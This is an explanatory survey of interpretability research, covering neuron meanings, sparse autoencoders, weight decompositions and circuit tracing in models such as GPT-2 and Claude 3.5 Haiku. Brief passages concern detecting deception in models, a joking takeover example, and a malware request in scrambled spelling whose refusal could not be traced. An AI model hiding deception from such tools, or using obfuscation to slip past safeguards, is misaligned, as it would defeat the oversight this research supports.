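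Studying networks during training would also help, because a final list of meanings can't establish the order in which a neuron acquired them. If recursive generalisation is correct, "iy" should come first, with the other meanings branching off later. Nanda and colleagues studied the addition network in this way.

Cammarata doesn't deny that superposition could exist. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the essay at length, he gives five possible reasons why a neuron may lack a good explanation:

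- the tools for examining it are poor;
- the explanation that people made with those tools is poor;
- the network learned badly, because of its design or its training data;
- the neuron branched into related meanings;
- the network packed unrelated things together because they rarely collide.

He thinks the last is rare enough to ignore in practice. In one of his examples, a neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on the letters "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found that both contained "pr" words.

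This is a good warning against giving up early, but the method can also fail by finding a common theme that is too loose. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates the essay's idea with an invented neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwi fruit, ceramic tiles and several other things, all of which Italy produces. That explanation would only describe the list unless tests showed that the neuron also fired for Italian products not on it and did not fire for similar products from elsewhere.

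### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most widely repeated numbers come from Cammarata's preliminary audits of language models. In 2023 he started a project at OpenAI to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning.

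Cammarata's other audit covered Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model from Alibaba. He counted poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity, rather than whole neurons. In the switch network, ReLU kept activations from going below zero, so each neuron had only a positive pole. Neurons in many newer language models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two poles may respond to different things. About 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

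The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the change between them can't be read as a fifty-fold improvement. In the 2023 project, another language model, GPT-4, wrote a short description of each neuron and then used it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each piece of a text. The researchers scored these predictions against the real activations. A low score could mean that the neuron had several meanings, but it could also mean that GPT-4 had written a bad description or predicted badly from a good one.

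In the 2026 audits, Cammarata used modern AI tools to check whether a neuron or pole has one main job. He allowed for related offshoots and for some other activity at low levels. As Head Topics notes, the results depend on the thresholds he used.

A neuron could pass a test for having one main function and still do badly on a test of how well a description of that function predicts its activations. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on 20 words that contain "iy" and at strength 3 on 200 assorted words. Detecting "iy" is clearly its main function, because all its strongest responses are to words containing it. But a description that predicts activity only for "iy" leaves out nearly half of the neuron's total squared activity (1,800 of 3,800).

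The 1.7% and 70% figures are at least for the same model. With a random sample of 500, chance would usually shift the result by no more than about four percentage points, so the difference must come from better tools, better descriptions or a looser standard. The two figures don't show how much each contributed. To find out, someone could apply the 2023 scoring to descriptions written with the 2026 tools.

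The Qwen figure also comes from a different model and counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A neuron that responds to tax law at one pole and football at the other has one meaning per pole, so it adds nothing to the polysemantic total. If 90% of poles have one meaning and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons have one meaning at each pole, and some of those will have two unrelated meanings. Counting poles is reasonable because later layers can respond differently to positive and negative activations, but the result doesn't show that 90% of neurons have one meaning.

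Other ways of counting give quite different answers. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into small, falsifiable conditions, and then groups similar conditions. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, a simplified version of the method found an average of about five groups per neuron. One group might concern words for causes and another the use of prepositions. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's figures, since Llama is a different model and related groups could count as variants of one job. But it does show that the number of meanings a neuron has depends on how different two responses must be to count as separate meanings. For example, "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" could count as three meanings or one.

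### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

This dispute is partly about words. Cammarata says that if a neuron has two or three meanings, people should treat it as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because they are similar from the network's point of view. That may be the right way to describe how the network learned, but it is less helpful for predicting the neuron's effect when the network processes a particular input. That prediction requires knowing which of the grouped meanings is active and whether later layers treat them alike.

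Nanda's other objections would apply even if everyone agreed on the standard. He worries that researchers can understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Olah and colleagues accepted a similar limit for their curve detectors in 2020, when they said that their seven lines of evidence couldn't fully exclude a rare second cause of firing. A rare exception hardly matters for most scientific purposes, but it could be decisive for someone checking that a model will never do a certain harmful thing.

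He also points out that neurons act in combination. In a deliberately absurd example that Hindustan Times gives, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The problem appears even in the counting network for two switches, where correct labels for the neurons left out how the output combines them. As networks get larger, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons.

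Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, where each solved piece limits what the neighbouring pieces can be. He therefore expects that a whole network may be easier to understand than only the parts people care about most. Researchers looking for "deception" among thousands of unexplained neurons have little to go on, but if they already knew what most neurons do, they could see which ones contribute to it. Larger models may also be easier to understand, since he finds that their neurons have narrower meanings and are easier to recognise.

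The crossword comparison depends on most of the early answers being right. A wrong word in a crossword soon clashes with the words that cross it, but a vague label such as "pointed things" may fit with almost anything around it. The dispute over loose standards therefore matters for the rest of his argument. Errors should become apparent as the map fills in if the labels are precise enough to clash when they are wrong. Otherwise, a map could look complete and still be wrong in many places.

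Cammarata and Nanda are closer on the importance of connections than you would think from the public argument. Cammarata writes that he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now thinks of them as controlling the flow of information. Hyperdimensional quotes him as saying that the better question is "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". A list of the inputs that excite the neuron isn't enough to answer that question, because the answer also depends on the weights that lead to later layers.

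An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, while some interpretability researchers said only that it was fine. thezvi thought the work was solid but overstated in places, and warned that the jump from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like comparison.

The essay has not been peer reviewed. Cammarata describes it as a working hypothesis and its audits as preliminary, and he calls the suggestion that studying a network's own neurons could be most of what interpretability needs highly speculative. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and that a technical companion paper, which IBTimes UK described as still to come, will cover them in more detail. The claim about the largest models matters most for current AI systems, and it needs published data and a replication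 by people outside Goodfire.

### Neurons as working parts

Some independent support for using neurons as units of explanation predates the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether neurons are any worse for explaining what a language model does than the directions found by sparse autoencoders. Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they expected single neurons to mix too many meanings to be useful.

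Arora and colleagues found that the neurons in a model's MLP blocks are as sparse as the directions from sparse autoencoders, in the sense that a small share of either is enough to account for a given piece of behaviour. They used gradients, the slopes that guide training, to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an output, then used these estimates to trace circuits made of neurons.

This finding supports Cammarata's practical advice to study a network's own parts before trying to untangle them. If superposition spread every feature thinly over a whole layer, researchers would expect to need many neurons to explain any one behaviour. But even when a behaviour depends on only a few neurons, each of them may have several meanings. A model could use the same 50 neurons whenever it does a certain kind of task, and also use each of them for unrelated jobs in other tasks, which a study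 of the first task wouldn't reveal. The result by Arora and colleagues is therefore consistent with both recursive generalisation and a moderate amount of superposition.

It also concerns only the MLP blocks. A transformer also has attention blocks, and it carries results from block to block in a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Neither is made of neurons in the sense used in Cammarata's audits. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects that researchers will need several tools. He describes the MLP blocks as already fairly sparse and tractable but expects other methods to work better for attention and the residual stream.

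## Looking for better units than neurons

Nothing in training gives any single number in the residual stream a meaning of its own, so explaining the stream requires units other than neurons. Researchers have looked for such units in directions that combine many activations, in the curved shapes that related activations form, and in pieces of the weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the recorded activations of the model they want to explain. The autoencoder's input, h, is the list of activations at one place in the model for one token (a word or part of a word). An encoder E turns h into a much longer list z, and a decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. Leaving out biases, this is

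z = ReLU(Eh)

ĥ = Dz

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The entries of z are called latents. Each latent has its own direction in D, with length fixed at 1, and ĥ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent. The squared term in the loss is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which pushes most latents to zero. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents. Training produces a dictionary of directions. Researchers label each direction by looking at the text that activates its latent, usually with a language model writing the labels.

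These dictionaries can be very large. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used 131,000 latents for one MLP block of Llama 3 8B. The largest dictionary mentioned in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has 16 million latents for a single layer of GPT-4. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model this way and then check, for example, that the model would never lie.

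A low loss doesn't guarantee sensible latents, however. Suppose a layer has only two numbers. The first is 1 for words that start with L, and the second is 1 for the word "lion", so "lamp" gives (1, 0) and "lion" gives (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent per number rebuilds both words perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ for "lion". Another dictionary does the same with

latent 1 = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), direction (1, 0)

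latent 2 = ReLU(1.41·h₂), direction (0.71, 0.71)

Now "lion" uses only latent 2, at strength 1.41, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ and training moves toward this dictionary. Latent 1 fires for "lamp" and "lemon" but not for "lion". A researcher could easily give it the obvious label, "starts with L", and miss the exception. Paulo and Belrose use the same pair, the letter L and "lion", as an example of a specific latent keeping a general one from firing where it should.

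*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the recorded activations, no method that only reconstructs the activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions.

### What the dictionaries miss, and how they differ

The difference between h and ĥ has no labels and can matter a lot. When researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the output of the 16-million-latent dictionary, the model did only as well as it would have after 10% of its training computation. This is a harsh measure, because late training improves a model slowly, so a small loss of accuracy can cancel most of the gains from it. But researchers also want to explain those late improvements.

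Paulo and Belrose tested whether the dictionaries are reproducible. They trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

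For Pythia 160M, a small language model, only 42% of 32,768 latents were shared between dictionaries. For the larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One dictionary had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label was a good predictor of where it fired. The latent paired with it in the second dictionary fired on small groups of letters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second dictionary would have had no sign that the first latent existed.

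Longer training increased the overlap, so part of the disagreement may come from stopping early. Dictionaries trained with the sparsity penalty also agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of latents shared. But larger dictionaries agreed less, which counts against the hope that a big enough dictionary would contain every feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses.

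### A control with random weights

If a method finds meaningful parts in a trained network, it should find fewer in an untrained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on several versions with random weights. One version had the weights from before training began, and another had new random weights with the same mean and spread as the trained ones.

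For 100 latents from each dictionary, a language model wrote a description of when the latent fires. A language model was then given the description and passages with some tokens marked, and had to judge whether the marked tokens made the latent fire. In many settings the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

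This last result suggests that the meaning comes from the input. A random network still turns the word "door" into much the same numbers each time it occurs. If the input is a sum of a few directions out of many, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same few terms in different directions. A latent for "door" is then easy to find and label, but it describes the text and the word's input vector rather than anything the network has learned to compute.

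A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found learned features. The latents from trained models may still be meaningful, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming otherwise. When they measured how many different tokens each latent responds to, they found that latents in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while those in random models mostly kept responding to one or a few. The labelling score doesn't reflect this difference because "fires on the word door" can be as accurate a description as one of an abstract idea.

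The control also reveals little about tests that interfere with the model. A random network predicts text very badly with or without interference, so it has no useful behaviour for a latent to explain. If removing a latent changes a trained model's answers in the expected way, the latent has passed a test that the labelling score doesn't include.

### Days on a circle

A sparse autoencoder describes activations as a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength. Networks can also arrange related values differently. The addition network placed numbers on circles, and larger language models do something similar with days of the week.

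To find such a shape, researchers write many sentences that differ only in the day they mention and record the model's activations on each. They then use principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the activations vary most, and plot the activations along those directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this with layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Days formed a loop, and years, ages and temperatures also formed smooth shapes in which similar values were neighbours. The "manifold" of the title is the mathematical name for a smooth curve or surface, though Bhalla and colleagues admit that nobody has established that these shapes strictly qualify.

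A shape in a plot could be a side effect that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers gradually moved activations from the average position for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the model's word probabilities changed smoothly.

The path matters when two points are further apart. If the seven days are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, and the point halfway along the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies. The point halfway along the arc is between Tuesday and Wednesday. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes this problem in a small network that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley. The network represented the car's position along a curve. Moving activations along the curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill, but moving them in a straight line produced garbled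 pictures or made the car jump.

Sparse autoencoders can represent a circle in two ways. Since a circle lies in a plane, a small fixed group of latents can describe every point on it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Alternatively, each latent can cover its own stretch of the circle, such as one day of the week, which they call tiling. The sparsity penalty tends to favour tiling. If four latents point north, south, east and west, a day at 51° needs two of them, with a total strength of 1.4, while a latent for that day alone needs a strength of only 1. Both methods preserve the activations, but a list of seven latents called "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on doesn't show that Sunday is next to Monday.

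In Llama, the dictionaries did neither cleanly. Bhalla and colleagues tested five designs at several sizes, keeping only dictionaries that accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the activations. Rebuilding a shape well took far more latents than the shape has dimensions, and many of these latents overlapped. Most dictionaries represented years with some latents that each fired on years ending in the same digit, and others that depended on the decade.

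Labels for such fragments can be misleading. Goodfire found a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". None of the 23 sparse autoencoder latents that rebuild the curve had a label that mentioned rhyme. Their labels included "Words beginning with 'Hor'", human evolutionary history, and the boundaries between tags in web code.

Researchers can try to regroup the latents that represent one curve afterwards. Comparing their directions in the dictionary is a poor way to do this, because latents that cover distant parts of a curve may point in unrelated directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked for groups of latents that regularly fire together or regularly exclude one another, after adjusting for how often each fires. Without any labels, this method recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one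 for the uncertainty of scientific measurements. They still consider the method unreliable, because a latent involved in several concepts makes the groups harder to separate. Collecting sentences about a chosen concept, such as days, works better for finding its curve, but only for concepts that researchers have thought to look for.

### Taking the weights apart

A dictionary of activations can be accurate without explaining how the weights turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing up the weights instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, takes a trained network and its data and produces a set of components. Each component is a complete set of weights for the network, and training adjusts the components to meet three demands:

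- They must be faithful, which here means that they add up to the original weights. The loss is the average squared difference.
- Few must be in use at a time. For each input, the method estimates every component's contribution from gradients, keeps the k largest and trains their sum to give the network's original output.
- They must be simple. The method penalises components whose matrices have a high rank. A matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, measures its input along one direction and sends the result out along one other direction.

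The network that stored five features in two numbers shows what the result should look like. Its matrix W has five columns, one for each corner of the pentagon. W is the sum of five rank-one matrices, each containing a different column of W and zeros elsewhere. When only feature 1 is on, the network needs only the matrix with the first column. Braun and colleagues recovered components like these with a small error. They also succeeded with two other toy networks, one that computes more functions than it has neurons and another that spreads its functions over several layers.

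The method was too expensive for anything bigger, because each component takes as much memory as the whole network. It also worked only if researchers chose k well, which requires knowing roughly how many components an input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They split every weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trained small networks to predict each piece's importance, g, for the current input. They then multiplied each piece by

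g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 can end up at any strength, and the network's output should still be the same. A penalty on g pushes the method to mark as few pieces as possible as important.

The random strengths matter because removing all the unimportant pieces at once is too weak a test. Suppose one piece adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unnecessary, but removing either one alone changes the output. Random strengths expose such pairs. On toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms, including in cases where the earlier method had failed.

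### A small language model in ten thousand pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The researchers added an adversary, a procedure that searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage, and trained the decomposition to withstand it. They also penalised pieces that are important for many inputs, because a rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated jobs.

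They decomposed the 24 matrices in the attention and MLP blocks. Of 38,912 available pieces, training used about 10,000, and an average token needed 205. Some pieces had clear roles. One fired on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and another on the word "it".

The method also works on attention, which had been hard to divide up because its computations can be spread over several heads, the parallel parts of an attention block. One pair of pieces directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing one piece of the pair sharply reduced attention to those tokens, while removing other pieces in the same group had little effect.

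Larger dictionaries of activations tend to split broad latents into narrower ones. The researchers compared their weight decomposition with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a block's output from its input. When they enlarged a transcoder dictionary from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, 57% of the latents in the smaller dictionary had more than one match in the larger. When they gave the weight decomposition eight times as many pieces, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. One would hope to see this stability if the network has a definite number of parts.

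The decomposition is still far from a perfect copy. When the model used only the pieces marked as important, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had reached after about 12% of its training computation. That is similar to the GPT-4 result, although here the replacement covered all four layers, and the two models are too different for a close comparison.

The adversary had a larger effect. After 20 steps of searching, it had changed the model's predicted probabilities by 0.83, as measured by KL divergence, and after 320 steps by 40. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal. The researchers argue that requiring complete resistance would be too strict, because an adversary can combine tiny, accidental effects that never matter in practice, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

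They also edited the model by changing one piece by hand, which made it complete emoticons with an "o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this better and with fewer side effects, and they had chosen this behaviour because it seemed to involve few pieces. The experiment shows that at least one piece does roughly what its label suggests. The model also has only 67 million weights, while Llama 3 8B, itself small by current standards, has more than a hundred times as many.

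### One correct set of parts, or several

The strongest evidence that a network has one correct set of parts comes from toy networks, where the mechanisms are known and the weight decompositions found them. The steady number of pieces in the language model also supports this view. Because a network has only one set of weights, it is natural to think that it performs one computation with definite parts, and that methods give different results because they have different flaws.

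But the decomposition of the same language model only partly replicated, which gives reason for doubt. When the researchers repeated it from a different random start and matched each piece to its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the direction a piece responds to and 0.48 for the direction it writes to, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole pieces it was only 0.28, partly because a piece matches well only if both directions do. These similarities are far above chance but still far from agreement. Transcoders trained one layer at a time reached 0.81, despite their tendency to split features into narrower ones.

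The researchers suspect that there may be many equally good decompositions. Training finds good weights partly because so many settings of the weights work well, and the same could be true of ways to divide the weights up. A more concrete reason is that two dictionaries can describe the same curve by dividing it at different points. For a curve that represents years, one dictionary might divide it at 1900, 1910 and 1920 and another at 1905, 1915 and 1925, so few of their latents would match. Bhalla and colleagues think this could explain much of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found, though nobody has shown how much.

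Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct either. The sparsity penalty favours the dictionary that merges "starts with L" into "lion", so every run might arrive at it. To choose between that dictionary and the one with separate latents, a researcher has to look at what later layers do. If those layers use the first number the same way for "lion" as for "lamp", the separate latents match the computation better, even though both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly. In the example of the years, later layers may give no reason to prefer one set of dividing lines, and then the choice is only a matter of convenience.

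## From parts to algorithms, and how much of the behaviour they explain

After choosing their units, researchers still need to find out which units work together on a given behaviour and what each one contributes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the work as a cycle in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, test those proposals against the network's behaviour, and start again if the tests fail.

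### How to find a circuit

Most searches for a circuit start with one narrow behaviour and follow roughly these steps:

1. Write many prompts that call for the behaviour, and choose a score for how well the network does on them.
2. Change or remove parts of the network and measure how much the score changes.
3. Keep the parts that matter, and replace the activations of all the others with values that carry no information about the answer.
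4. Compare the score of this reduced network with that of the full one.

The result of an ablation can depend on the replacement values. Suppose a part outputs 6 when a name in the prompt has occurred twice and 5 when it hasn't. Setting the part to zero removes the information about repetition, but it also removes a constant 5 that later layers may depend on. Researchers therefore often use mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts. If none of those prompts repeats a name, the average is 5, and the ablation removes only the information about repetition. If all of them do, the average is 6, and later layers receive the value for a repeated name whatever the prompt.

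### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt at the time to reverse engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish.

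The model gives every possible next word a score called a logit. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. For each head, they took its activation from a sentence with three unrelated names and copied it into a normal run, but only along the head's direct route to the output, keeping the other heads' activations normal. This technique, called path patching, separates a head's own effect from the effects it has through other heads. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. They then used path patching again to find the heads that influenced those, and so on back through the model. They sorted the 26 heads they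 found into seven groups.

| Heads | What they do in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", find the first one |
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that copy to find where the first one was |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
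| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Together, most of these heads carry out a method a person might use: list the names, cross out any that occur twice, and say the one left. The researchers checked the groups' roles separately. For example, they calculated from the weights what each of the three name movers would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

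The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. The position has the larger effect in ruling out that name as the answer, which would have been hard to guess.

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, or 87% of the original. They kept only 1.1% of the combinations of head and word position. But they left all the MLP blocks in place and didn't explain them, and the model can't do the task without the MLP blocks after the first.

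Their score also covers only part of the behaviour. The model gives the right name an average probability of 49%, so about half the probability goes to other words. The circuit explains why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. The ablated heads are set to their average activations on sentences with the same grammar, and those averages can still include the information that a name comes next.

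### Backups and rival circuits

To check that they had found all the name movers, the researchers removed the three known ones together. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy the name. They selected the eight with the largest effect as backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, but one attended more to "John". Wang and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that this self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so favours networks that can work without them.

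Because of self-repair, a part can be important even if ablating it has little effect. The damaged network may also work differently from the intact one, so a circuit that researchers find by removing parts can include parts that normally do something else.

Redundancy also allows several circuits to explain the same behaviour equally well. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that contains two identical circuits, here called P and Q, and answers correctly if either one works. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If the researcher instead keeps P and ablates everything else, P gets a perfect score, as Q would in the same test, so each looks like the whole explanation even though the model contains both.

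Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. In the example, removing P leaves the P circuit empty, while the full model still works because it can use Q.

They applied this test to their own circuit and to a simpler one with about half as many heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers. With everything else ablated, the simpler circuit reproduced the model's score about as well as the full one, but removing whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets, so the researchers also searched for the most damaging ones. They found large mismatches between circuit and model for both circuits. The worst for the full circuit was 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference.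 The heads in these subsets came from several groups, and the researchers couldn't say what they had in common.

The 87% means that the 26 heads, with the MLP blocks intact, are enough to produce most of the preference between the two names, though the model may have other ways to produce it.

### Sentences outside the original set

If the model rules out names that occur twice, a second mention of Mary should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this with passages that introduced both names, mentioned Mary again (for instance, "Mary had a good day"), and then had John give something away. The model rated "John" as more likely than the correct answer, "Mary", in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7% without the extra mention. When the extra mention was of John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the longer text wasn't the cause.

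This supports the idea that the model detects duplicates, but it also shows that the explanation is incomplete. If the model only crossed out every name that occurs twice, no name would be left in these passages, yet it still preferred the right one more than three quarters of the time. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which couldn't happen in the original sentences, and the researchers didn't work out what the model did next. They also concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

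Even the claim that the model does this task almost perfectly depends on the measure. The 99.3% figure counts the model as right if it favours the correct name over the other one, even if its most likely next word is "the". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got only 79.7% of such prompts right, but it may have counted successes differently.

Wang and colleagues also took a first look at GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model. As in the smaller model, only a few heads had a large direct effect on the output, but some of them didn't attend to either name. Sawant and Krejčí say that reverse engineering would be practically doomed if similar networks didn't learn similar circuits, because researchers would have to start again with each one. The GPT-2 medium results give only limited support for the assumption that similar networks learn similar circuits,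 even within one family of models.

### From one circuit to one prompt

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that automates much of this work by tracing how a model produces one word in response to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

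The method replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a kind of dictionary in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The dictionary for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which an average of 235 were active on each token. The resulting "replacement model" is only a rough copy. In a test on an 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

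To make the copy's output exactly match the original's on one prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the dictionary's output differs from the real MLP block's. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the earlier ones, at their original values. The error terms guarantee the match, so it is no evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original.

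An attribution graph shows what contributed to the output. Its nodes are the active latents, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the possible next words. The strength of a connection is the first node's activation multiplied by the weight between the two nodes. For example, if a latent for "Texas" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a latent that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 1.5 to that latent. If a latent for "say a capital" contributes 2 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total is 4, and an eighth of it is unexplained. Error terms have no incoming connections, so their contributions can't be traced further back.

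Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. An automatic procedure removes the weakest nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group latents with similar meanings by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The attribution graph contained both routes. "Dallas" latents activated "Texas" latents, which combined with "capital" latents to promote "Austin", and "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin".

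The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in Haiku itself. They chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but had little effect on the "say a capital" latents. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it answer with something other than a capital. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" latents found using a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento", California's capital.

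The last experiment is the most convincing, because memorising "Dallas, therefore Austin" wouldn't explain the answer "Sacramento". It shows that Haiku can use a representation of the state to choose the capital, but not how much of the normal answer comes from that route and how much from the shortcut. The interventions were also strong. To suppress a group, the researchers set its latents to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which is more drastic than removing them. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

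### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves rather than using a fixed test, and the published examples come from the successes. They say that even in these examples, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the failures occur because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It leaves out the interesting step, in which the model finds that word by attending to what followed "Aunt" earlier. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter in front of 1945, but not to anything that explains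 why 1945 is right.

Error terms can hide the mechanism too. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. A graph also shows only active latents, so it can miss cases where a latent mattered because it stayed off. For example, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which are on by default until a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why it makes up an answer, researchers have to find out what switched those latents off.

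It is also hard to go from one prompt to a general rule. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The twelve graphs would therefore contain different parts, even though the model does the same thing each time.

They also made the same small changes to the replacement and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They then diverged more with each layer, especially in size. Predictions about nearby steps are therefore more reliable than predictions about long chains of steps.

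### Testing the method on a known mechanism

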